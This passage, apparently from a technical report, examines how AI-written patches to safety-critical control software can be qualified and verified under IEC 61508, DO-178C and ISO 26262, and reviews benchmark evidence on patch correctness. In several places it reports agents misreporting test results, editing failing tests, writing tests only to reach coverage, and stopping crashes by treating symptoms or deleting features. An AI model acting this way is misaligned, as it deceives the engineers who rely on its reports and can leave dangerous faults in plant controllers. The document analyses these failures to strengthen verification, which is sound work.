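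Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant, objects more bluntly in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a post to a mailing list for system safety specialists. He writes that the quick answer to whether code from a language model can satisfy any of these standards is "no". Part 3 of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements, and a model might produce a false report that it had met them all. That is a good reason not to let a model certify its own work, but the objection doesn't apply to a company whose engineers produce the documents and check the code themselves. Ladkin also points out that none of the standards provides for code written by a language model, but they make no special provision for code written by a tired or inexperienced programmer either.

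### What it takes to verify a patch fully

The standards do not require programmers to be qualified as tools are. They require extensive checking instead, because programmers are expected to make mistakes. This is the best reason to believe that ordinary verification can also cope with an AI author. The comparison with a compiler is weaker because an agent's patch is new each time and only the company that requested it uses it. A popular compiler has thousands of users, so somebody has probably already reported a given fault.

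Qualifying the agent like a code generator would also miss much of the danger. According to Pothon, qualification shows that a generator translates a design into source code completely and correctly. It does not show that the design is right. The start-up bypass fault in the timer patch was a design fault. The new comparison was correctly written in C, so evidence about translation would not have revealed the fault.

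The claim that the ordinary process verifies everything is most doubtful for old systems with missing requirements. At the plant, for example, no review or test could establish that a trip count of two is correct. Qualifying the AI wouldn't supply the missing requirements, since even a perfect code generator needs a specification to work from.

A company can also lose the benefit of the argument by accident if it relies on the agent's own test report. An agent usually reports that it ran the tests and they passed, but that report is itself the output of an unqualified tool. The agent could have run an old version, skipped a slow test or edited a test that kept failing. The company should therefore run the tests again on a system that the agent cannot change. It can also check whether the evidence still covers every objective when it excludes everything the agent wrote except the patch.

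### When AI also tests, reviews or analyses the patch

Companies will want to use AI to check patches as well as write them, since checking now takes most of the time. Each such use needs a separate decision under section 12.2 on whether the AI must be qualified.

If a model drafts test cases and an engineer reviews them against the requirements, the model needs no qualification. If the company accepts the tests unread, it relies on the model to test the requirements properly. Tests that a model derives from its own patch are particularly weak. For example, if the model wrote the patch to trip after two readings when the requirement called for more, its test would also expect a trip after two, and the test would pass.

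An AI reviewer that works in addition to a human one also needs no qualification, because it doesn't replace any of the human review. If it takes over part of that review, it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at any software level. The 14 objectives at TQL-5 look manageable, especially as the company would need no data from the model's maker. However, the company would still have to specify exactly which errors the reviewer must find and demonstrate that it finds them, which is close to impossible for a broad task such as "find anything wrong with this patch". Using the same model to write and review the patch would also raise a problem of independence, since the reviewer may repeat the author's mistake.

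Impact analysis is the use most likely to make a model need qualification when the company doesn't expect it. Suppose a model reports that the timer patch cannot affect the start-up bypass, and the engineer therefore skips the bypass tests. The company has used the model's answer to reduce verification work, so the model meets criterion 2. On Level A or B software, it would need TQL-4, which means its requirements would have to describe everything it can do and somebody would have to verify that it meets them. A company can avoid this by using the model only to add to the list of affected parts.

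### Review when there are many patches

Section 12.2 treats the output as either verified or not verified, but the record of a review doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the patch.

Suppose one agent patch in 50 contains a dangerous edit and reviewers catch 95% of them. At 20 patches a year, one dangerous edit would get through about every 50 years. At 2,000 patches a year, two would get through every year. If the larger workload also reduced the reviewers' catch rate to 80%, eight would get through every year. These figures are invented, but they show that a review process that is adequate for a programmer's output can be inadequate for an agent's, even if both make mistakes equally often.

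In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) deal with this more directly than the standards do. They classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and the observability of its output (roughly, how easily people can inspect it). They then compare the safeguards for each use with those that engineers already apply to conventional automation. They consider the mistakes of relying on the models too much and of rejecting them without good reason. They conclude that models can bring substantial benefits, but are also "a significant source of development risk" without appropriate safeguards.

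Adding autonomy to the criteria is helpful because DO-178C puts an agent that suggests one line to an engineer under the same criterion as an agent that rewrites 300 files overnight. An engineer could realistically inspect the one line but would probably only skim the 300 files. A company could make its claim to fully verify the agent's output more credible by limiting the size of each patch and the number that one person reviews in a day. It could also plant known faults in some patches and measure how many the reviewers find. If they miss many, the company should not make that claim.

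### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A model that writes code would have to be qualified under criterion 1, and the case for qualifying it fails at several points. Qualification is the obvious alternative if review cannot keep up, because it would allow less checking of the model's output.

A company would first have to write verifiable tool operational requirements, which define what it needs the tool to do. For a conventional code generator, the tool's own requirements then set out all the rules for translating a design into source code, and testers check each rule. A language model has no such list of rules, and its input may be a fault report in ordinary English. The requirement "The tool shall correctly repair the fault described" is clear, but nobody can test it for every possible fault.

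The company could narrow the requirement until somebody could test it, for example by allowing the model only to replace one form of time comparison with another. But a short conventional script could do that job the same way every time and would be far easier to qualify. A language model is worth using because it can do a wide range of tasks, and that range makes it impossible to write complete requirements for it.

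Under DO-330, the tool's requirements must also identify its failure modes and specify how it should respond to them to avoid producing wrong output. A conventional generator can stop with an error message when a design is ambiguous. A language model may respond with a question, but it may equally produce fluent code based on a guess. At every qualification level, DO-330 also requires an analysis of how the tool's known problems affect its intended use. A compiler's maker can publish a list of defects, but a comparable list would hardly be possible for a language model, because its errors don't come from particular faulty lines that someone could find and number.

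If a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, one successful test proves little about the next run. Testers could instead measure how often the model makes mistakes. By the same arithmetic as for the plant's pressure trip, they would need about 3,000 patches in a row without a dangerous fault to be 95% confident that the rate of such faults is below one in 1,000. The patches would have to come from tasks that resemble the real ones, and testers would have to check each patch thoroughly. Even then, they would have only a failure rate, whereas DO-330 calls for evidence that the tool complies with its requirements.

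Most companies reach the best models through a provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw a model. Under DO-330, a developer can reuse earlier qualification evidence without further work only if the tool's version, requirements and environment stay the same. A change to the tool requires an impact analysis and possibly new tests. This is burdensome even for conventional tools under active development. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks C code by mathematical proof, notes that each release that changes the program's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

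### Frozen models and qualified checkers

One proposed solution is to download a model, store the exact version with the project's records and run it on the company's computers. If the settings that control randomness, the software and the hardware all stay the same, the model should normally give the same answer to the same prompt. The company would then decide when to change the version, and it could build a record of how the model performs on the company's code.

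Freezing a model stops its version from changing and makes its output vary less, but it does not supply the missing requirements. If the model cuts the number of readings from three to two, the frozen version will repeat that change every time. The company also gives up later improvements and may have to use a weaker model, since the strongest ones are not available for download. Freezing a model is therefore sensible practice, but it does not provide a way to qualify the model.

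Using a qualified checker on the output of an unqualified generator is more promising. According to Pothon's description of DO-330's advice, the developer has to consider whether the checker covers all the verification objectives that apply to the generator's output, and whether it is set up correctly. The developer must also prevent the generator from interfering with the checker and avoid a single error that affects both tools, for example through a shared library.

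Qualifying a checker can take much less work than qualifying a code generator. A checker that replaces only its own check must meet 14 objectives at TQL-5, whatever the level of the software, while a generator of Level A code whose output goes unverified must meet 76. A company could qualify a small program that compares each patch with the modification request and rejects changes outside the functions named there. This program would have blocked the new trip count in the timer patch, but it would have accepted the new comparison, including the bypass fault, because the request covered that function. Someone would still have to check the remaining objectives, such as whether the code meets its requirements. A qualified proof tool could do some of that work, but only for precisely stated properties.

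The model could also write a conventional tool instead of the patch, though this option is less discussed. If the faulty comparison appeared in 400 places, the model could write a script that replaced them all. Engineers could then review and qualify the script, which does the same thing every time, instead of qualifying the model. This suits repetitive repairs, but checking the patch is quicker for a single fault in one function.

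### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 may add

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft technical specification on AI and functional safety, may eventually provide more guidance on AI tools. It covers AI inside safety functions and AI used to "design, develop and verify" them, according to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications.

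The catalogue entry for Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the specification as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so a company can't yet rely on it in an argument to an assessor. In aviation, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate line of work for the agency between 2024 and 2027.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that preceded TS 22440, gives some idea of the approach. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report offers an example classification with two axes, one of which is usage level, from A to D. Level B covers AI used only during development, for instance as an off-line support tool. The level is B1 if the function developed with the AI can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot.

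The other axis is the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For class III, the report found no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Large language models are deep learning models, which the report classes as more likely to belong in class II or III.

The table doesn't consider whether engineers verify the output, so it doesn't show that AI-written patches are unacceptable. A class III model poses a different risk when engineers fully check every patch than when its patches go straight into the controller. The appendix in TS 22440 will be most useful if it distinguishes these cases and specifies how much checking is enough.

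### The timer patch's author under each scheme

The plant follows IEC 61508, so only the row for that standard in the table below applies to it directly. The other rows cover hypothetical cases in which the same code and agent are used for a Level B avionics box or a car.

| Scheme | Engineers verify the whole patch | The company relies on the patch unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level B | Criterion 1, no qualification | Criterion 1, TQL-2 |
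| IEC 61508 | T3, with the checks as measures to control the tool's faults | T3, with evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 and qualification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Usage level B1, class II or III | Usage level B1, class II or III |

The TR 5469 row assumes that a pressure trip counts as automated decision-making, since it shuts down the plant without human approval. The ISO 26262 row assumes high confidence that the carmaker would detect the agent's errors, which is generous for old code. If some of the software's requirements are missing, the carmaker might be able to justify only medium confidence, which would put the agent at TCL2 and require qualification. ISO 26262's graded levels suit legacy software better than the yes-or-no test in DO-178C.

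The chemical plant needs only modest paperwork for the tool. The engineer records the agent as T3, names the model and version, and lists the ways it could fail, including edits that nobody requested, with a measure against each. Tracing every changed line to a requirement addresses the trip count, and the test that moves the counter forward 25 days addresses the bypass. An assessor can judge these measures without knowing how the model works.

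## Who must check the patch, and how independently

A company that doesn't qualify its coding agent has to rely on whoever checks the patch. A checker who shares the author's mistaken belief about the timer will probably miss the same fault. The standards therefore require independence for some checks, meaning someone other than the author must do them.

### Independence in the three standards

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it. The person who writes code from a set of low-level requirements must not also write the test cases for those requirements. The number of objectives that require independence rises steeply with the software level.

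| Level | All objectives | Independent verification | Independent quality assurance | Total with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Level B count matches the one in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C. The study lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at that level, such as checking that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level A requires independence for 12 more, such as checking that the test procedures are correct.

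At Levels C and D, only the quality assurance staff have to be independent, and they check that the team followed its plans. An engineer working on Level C software could therefore prompt an agent, read the patch and test it without anyone else looking at the code. The same rule applies to handwritten code.

The best-known independence rule in IEC 61508 covers the functional safety assessment, in which an assessor judges whether the system achieves the required safety. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the rule's table from the 2010 edition. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the more independent option is appropriate when the design is complex or the technology is new to the company. The plant's pressure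 trip is SIL 2, so an assessor could reasonably ask for an independent department the first time the plant uses an AI-written patch.

Omron explains that an in-house unit can count as an independent organisation if it has separate management and resources, but a small firm may have to hire an outsider even to get an independent person. The third edition's levels of independence will apply to what IEC calls "functional safety assurance activities". That term is broader than "assessment", so the levels may also affect who can review and test a patch.

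IEC 62304 doesn't require independent verification. The manufacturer decides who does which task, so one engineer could both write and test the class C software of an infusion pump. The FDA's old quality rules required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485, which has replaced most of those rules, requires only representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. The FDA's 2002 validation guidance recommends independent evaluation, especially for higher-risk products, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

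### Who counts as the author

These definitions assume that a person wrote the code. A company could argue that the agent is the author of the timer patch and that the engineer who prompted it is an independent checker, which would let one person satisfy the rule alone.

This is a poor reading of the rule. The engineer decided what to tell the agent, read its explanation and may have steered it through several attempts. If the engineer's fault report mentioned only premature trips, both the engineer and the agent might overlook a failure to trip. It is safer to treat the engineer as the developer and have a colleague do the independent checks.

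If a second session of the same model writes the tests, the verification still isn't independent, because the session doesn't count as a second person. DO-178C allows a tool to replace the independent checker, but the tool must be qualified. In practice, tests written by a model count as independent verification only after an engineer who didn't develop the patch has reviewed them against the requirements.

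A second model may still find faults, and how many it finds depends partly on what it shares with the first. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts an older engineering standard's distinction between technical, managerial and financial independence to coding agents. On the technical side, a checker with a separate context starts a new session and sees none of the conversation, reasoning or tests of the agent that wrote the patch. If that agent had wrongly concluded that two high readings were enough, the checker would not start from the same conclusion. A separate model, trained by another company, may also miss different faults.

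Organisational independence depends on who controls the check. Sion and April require that the builder's process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Buying models from two suppliers doesn't achieve this if one team prompts both and decides which results to keep. Incentives can also undermine a check that looks independent. If a manager tells the verifying agent to get the build to pass, it has the same goal as the agent that wrote the patch, even if they come from different suppliers.

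### Separate authors who make the same mistakes

The classic evidence on this subject is a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This method works well only if different versions rarely fail on the same input.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

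Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They also warned that one small program might not be typical.

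The result matters for tests as well as for voting. A tester who works out the expected answer for each case is in effect writing a second version of part of the program. If the programmer and the tester both forget that the clock overflows, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many programs by different agents and in different languages failed on the same inputs. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

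Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes a mistake that only one program makes. About a third of the groups still failed, on average about 416 times each. No group failed more than 419 times, so nearly all of the failing groups probably contained the same shared mistake.

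Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much using different models reduces shared failures. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs from different models gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, and a clock about to overflow is one such input. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

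A company therefore can't simply multiply the author's error rate by the checker's. With the invented rates used earlier, one patch in 50 is dangerous and the checker misses 5% of those, so one patch in 1,000 would get through if their mistakes were independent. But if the checker thinks like the author and misses half of the dangerous patches, one in 100 would get through. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

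### Does a fresh context or a different model help more?

Sion and April tested this directly. They used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification of ten requirements and a correct reference program. They prepared 46 seeded faults, which were small deliberate errors in the reference programs that the basic tests missed but a hidden set of tests caught. Sion and April wrote the documents service, and two AI models that took no other part in the study wrote the other two.

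The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the basic tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context then wrote more tests. In one arrangement, it had to write tests from the specification alone before it could read the code. The verifier was either another session of the same model or GPT-5.5, from a different provider. Sion and April ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

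| Who wrote the tests | What the test writer could see | Seeded faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected the reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, basic tests and code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
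| Other provider's model | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The fresh context helped. The same-model verifier that worked in two stages did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006). Typically, the builder had programmed a subtle rule correctly but never tested it. For example, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to one login session. The verifier's tests detected the two faults of this kind in six of ten chances, and the builder's tests detected them in none.

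The verifier from the other provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so this doesn't show that a different model is useless as a checker. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, and it used little more than half as many tokens. Ron and Nogueira's results concern whether models make the same mistakes, while this result also depends on how thoroughly each model tests. A good checker needs enough skill as well as different blind spots, so a company shouldn't choose a weaker model just because another firm made it.

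A larger limit of the study is that the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs, so Sion and April could not measure whether a verifier catches a builder's real mistakes or a misunderstanding that the two share. They measured how well the tests would catch an error that someone introduced later. The builder and the two-stage verifier differed on only 12 of the 46 faults, and on none in the loans service. Results from three small services are also weak evidence about a large control program.

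Wrong tests, which the study calls false oracles, were rare, but a fault in the researchers' test software made them look common. The software ran some valid tests incorrectly and reported them as failures. These made up 282 of the 323 tests first counted as invalid. Using these results to control releases would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs with the two-stage verifier. Rerunning the affected tests properly reduced this to eight runs, still far too many for an automatic gate. An engineer has to check why a test failed before rejecting the patch or the test.

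Verifiers that started from the specification alone also found gaps in it, and listed at least one open question in 91% of runs. This may be the most useful result for the chemical plant. A fresh model that had to write tests for the pressure trip from the surviving documents could flag that they don't specify how many high readings the trip needs. An engineer would then have to decide the number before seeing that the patch uses two.

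### Why full coverage would miss the timer fault

Companies often measure how thorough their tests are by structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. From Level C upwards, DO-178C requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement. From Level B, it also requires decision coverage, meaning that every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning that the tests show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At SIL 2, IEC 61508 highly recommends statement coverage and recommends the other two.

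Suppose the controller trips when the delay is over and there have been three high readings. Three tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Delay over? | Three high readings? | Trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Only the delay differs between the first two tests, so the delay must have changed the result. The first and third tests show in the same way that the readings can change it. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

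The faulty timer comparison, `now >= deadline`, has only one condition. Two tests therefore give it full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage, and the faulty code passes both:

| Test | `now` | `deadline` | Correct result | Old code's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 1,000 | 1,500 | Not over | Not over |
| At the deadline | 1,500 | 1,500 | Over | Over |
| Delay crosses the overflow | 4,294,967,000 | 204 | Not over | Over |
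| Check comes after the overflow | 10 | 4,294,967,200 | Over | Not over |

The last two are the wrap-around tests that the impact analysis identified as necessary. They expose the fault but don't raise coverage, which is already 100%. DO-178C's guidance on robustness tests, which cover abnormal conditions, specifically includes testing overflow protection in time-dependent functions. An independent tester who followed that guidance would have found the fault at any coverage level.

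The agent's new comparison also has a single condition, so the same two ordinary tests cover it fully while the start-up bypass fault remains.

Coverage is meant to reveal gaps in tests written from the requirements. An agent told to raise coverage to 100% can read the code and write whatever inputs reach the missing branches. Full coverage is then little evidence that the program does what the plant needs. A better check on the tests is to restore the old comparison and run them again. If they still pass, they don't test the repair. Mutation analysis applies this idea systematically by making many small changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect.

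### How much human review can catch

Human review finds some faults that tests are likely to miss. One program in Knight and Leveson's experiment used the wrong array index, `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`. An attentive reader could have spotted the mistake quickly, but the program failed on only 1,297 of a million inputs, so it had about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Reviewers are less reliable when they hurry. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. At that speed, a 10,000-line change would take more than 22 hours to read, and longer to review carefully. The study predates coding agents, and there is little comparable evidence on how many faults engineers catch in AI-written patches to certified software.

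People also tend to relax when a machine seems to be doing the checking. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had an automated aid on a simulated flight task missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without the aid missed 3%. Perry and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that programmers with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Neither experiment involved trained safety reviewers, who may do better. But a reviewer who starts with the agent's confident summary of the timer patch is in a similar position to the students with the aid, because the summary may leave out the changed trip count.

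Human-written patches depend on the same review as AI-written ones. Companies have never had perfect reviewers, yet authorities have accepted their software for decades. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI-written patch because a reviewer might miss something, but accept a programmer's patch checked by the same reviewer.

This reply is convincing for a short patch that one engineer has studied and another checks, but weaker when the reviewer is the only person who reads the patch. A programmer's patch normally gets human scrutiny twice, while its author writes it and again during review, whereas an agent's patch may get it only during review. The company can add a second human check by requiring the engineer who requested the patch to explain every changed line to the independent reviewer.

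Sion and April think reviewing code line by line cannot keep up with agents. They would instead have people approve a "Verification Contract" that lists what a program must guarantee and what evidence would show it. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, while the code may grow much faster. Their experiment didn't test this idea, and they say it still needs a study with real users.

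The contract would suit new software with good requirements better than the plant's old controller. Because there is no record of the number of high readings, the contract would probably not mention it, so cutting it from three to two could satisfy every guarantee. For old code with missing records, someone still has to read every changed line, preferably before opening the agent's summary.

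## How reliable AI-written patches have proved

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on how often agents get patches wrong, which depends on what counts as wrong. The loosest measure is whether a patch passes the available tests. It is harder to show that the patch removes the fault for every input, including untested ones, and changes nothing else. The timer patch repairs the delay before a trip and could pass the plant's whole test suite, but it also brings back the start-up bypass and lowers the trip count.

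Most of the evidence comes from patches for security flaws in open-source programs. These flaws are easy to study because the attacker's input usually crashes the program, so a computer can check whether a patch stops the crash. Certified control code is rarely public, and its faults often cause wrong actions instead of crashes, so results from open-source programs are only indirect evidence about a plant controller.

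### Why passing the tests proves so little

Tests cover only a small part of what a program can do. An agent also uses them to decide when to stop editing, so they are no longer an independent check on the finished patch.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies of this problem in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. In one study, two models attempted 449 repair tasks with AI-written tests, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. Of the patches that passed the visible tests, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% from GPT-4o failed the hidden ones. The models then revised their patches using the visible test results. The number of Claude's patches that passed the visible tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose from 50 to 64, so most of the apparent improvement was false. Both models are old, but any agent that keeps editing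 until its tests pass can have the same problem.

Many of these patches stop a symptom without fixing its cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments together, and another part of the program crashed when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the packing. The AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which prevented the reported crash, but the program could still continue with the wrong arguments.

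In a safety controller, a patch that prevents a crash but leaves the program running with wrong values can be worse than the crash. Many controllers have a watchdog, a circuit that puts the plant into a safe state if the program stops responding. A simple watchdog does not react while the program keeps running, even if its values are wrong.

To check a patch, researchers can replay the crash, rerun the developers' tests and search for similar inputs that cause crashes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all three checks and still leave the defect reachable by another path. Expert review is usually more reliable, but it is too slow for a large backlog.

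### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and patch security flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the flaws for the contest, so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

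Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), so a company using one system should expect lower rates. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task, but tasks included more than patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a patch, an input that proved a flaw existed, a verdict on a report from an analysis tool, or a bundle of linked results. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, but this includes the cost of finding flaws and of several teams working on the same ones. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the time experts spent checking the patches.

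The contest organisers tested each patch on crashing inputs from all the teams. They also checked patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching agents. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that 83.8% of the winning team's patches and 79.2% of the runner-up's were correct. Two other teams scored 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. One team reached 100%, probably helped by strict filtering and by which flaws it patched. Its filter included five minutes of fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

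The contest penalized mistakes lightly. A team that got half its submissions for a program wrong lost only 6% of its points for that program. That leniency is reasonable in a contest meant to encourage new methods, but no assessor would accept it for a safety controller.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts reviewed the patches that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. They found that 20 of the 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from the other agent. One patch to an image library, for example, stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

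The winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the exercise with models available in February 2026. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of model and agent program, each run once. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of its passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

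Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, with some patches counted more than once. The most common cause, with 55 entries, was that the patch altered or broke something the program was supposed to do. Another 38 treated the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. The agent's change to the trip count is of the most common kind, so it is a realistic mistake to plan for.

### Stricter checks on newer agents

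PatchBench, the September 2026 benchmark by Shen and colleagues, comes closest to measuring separately whether a patch passes the available test, removes the fault and leaves everything else alone. It contains 213 flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model could not simply copy a fix from its training data. They chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions listed in the crash report, and prepared a correct reference patch for each by hand.

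They used fuzzing to find more inputs that triggered each flaw, and checked that the agent's patch stopped all of those crashes. They also ran harmless inputs and required the patched program to produce the same output as the reference program. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests.

| Agent and model | Stops the reported crash | Stops related crashes | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes all checks |
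|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

In the two OpenHands rows, GPT-5 stopped the reported crash almost as often as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of tasks on which it passed all the checks was 16 percentage points lower. A company that tests patches only by replaying the crash would therefore see little of the considerable improvement in models.

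Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the score for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the reported crash but failed another check, 41 only added an incomplete check to the code near the crash. In another case, an agent stopped a crash by deleting the entire feature where it occurred.

Even the strictest score is slightly too high, because about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed. But Shen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult flaws, and stronger models have come out since, so 59% is a poor estimate of how today's best agents would do on an average bug. The gap between 97% and 59% is still good evidence against relying on one test.

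*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports similar results from a manual audit of 51 patches from an AI repair tool, all of which had stopped the reported crash. Seventeen were equivalent to the developers' own repairs, another 17 blocked the dangerous memory access but weren't fully equivalent, and the remaining 17 broke intended functions.

Agents may also do worse on private code than on public benchmarks. On an older set of public flaws, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the reported crash in 97.3% of tasks. But about a quarter of the patches that Shen and colleagues collected from three agents closely resembled fixes that human developers had already published. The models may have memorised those fixes, although the resemblance doesn't prove it, since a simple flaw may have one obvious fix. Nobody has published a fix for the plant's controller, so an agent couldn't rely on a memorised one there.

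### When the stricter checks are wrong

Wu and colleagues also discuss SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 ordinary software problems. In one audit, researchers ran all the projects' available tests on 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and found that 68 were wrong. They then compared each patch with the developers' fix on new inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

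When an AI-written patch behaves differently from the developers' fix, reviewers can call the difference a mistake only if they know what the program should have done. If a legacy controller's requirements were missing, they would be unable to judge many of these differences. For example, a comparison would show that two high readings now trip the plant, but not whether two is acceptable.

Another project, SWE-ABS, strengthened the same benchmark's tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (about 20%) that had passed the original tests. The researchers first had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required some peculiarity of the developers' fix and could have rejected good patches that solved the problem differently.

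### Embedded code and MISRA rules

There is less research on code for vehicles and machines, and most of it is older. Much of it concerns MISRA, a family of coding rules that forbid risky uses of C and C++. For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++. A static analyser, which checks code without running it, found between 13 and 67 violations in each program. DeepSeek-V3's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

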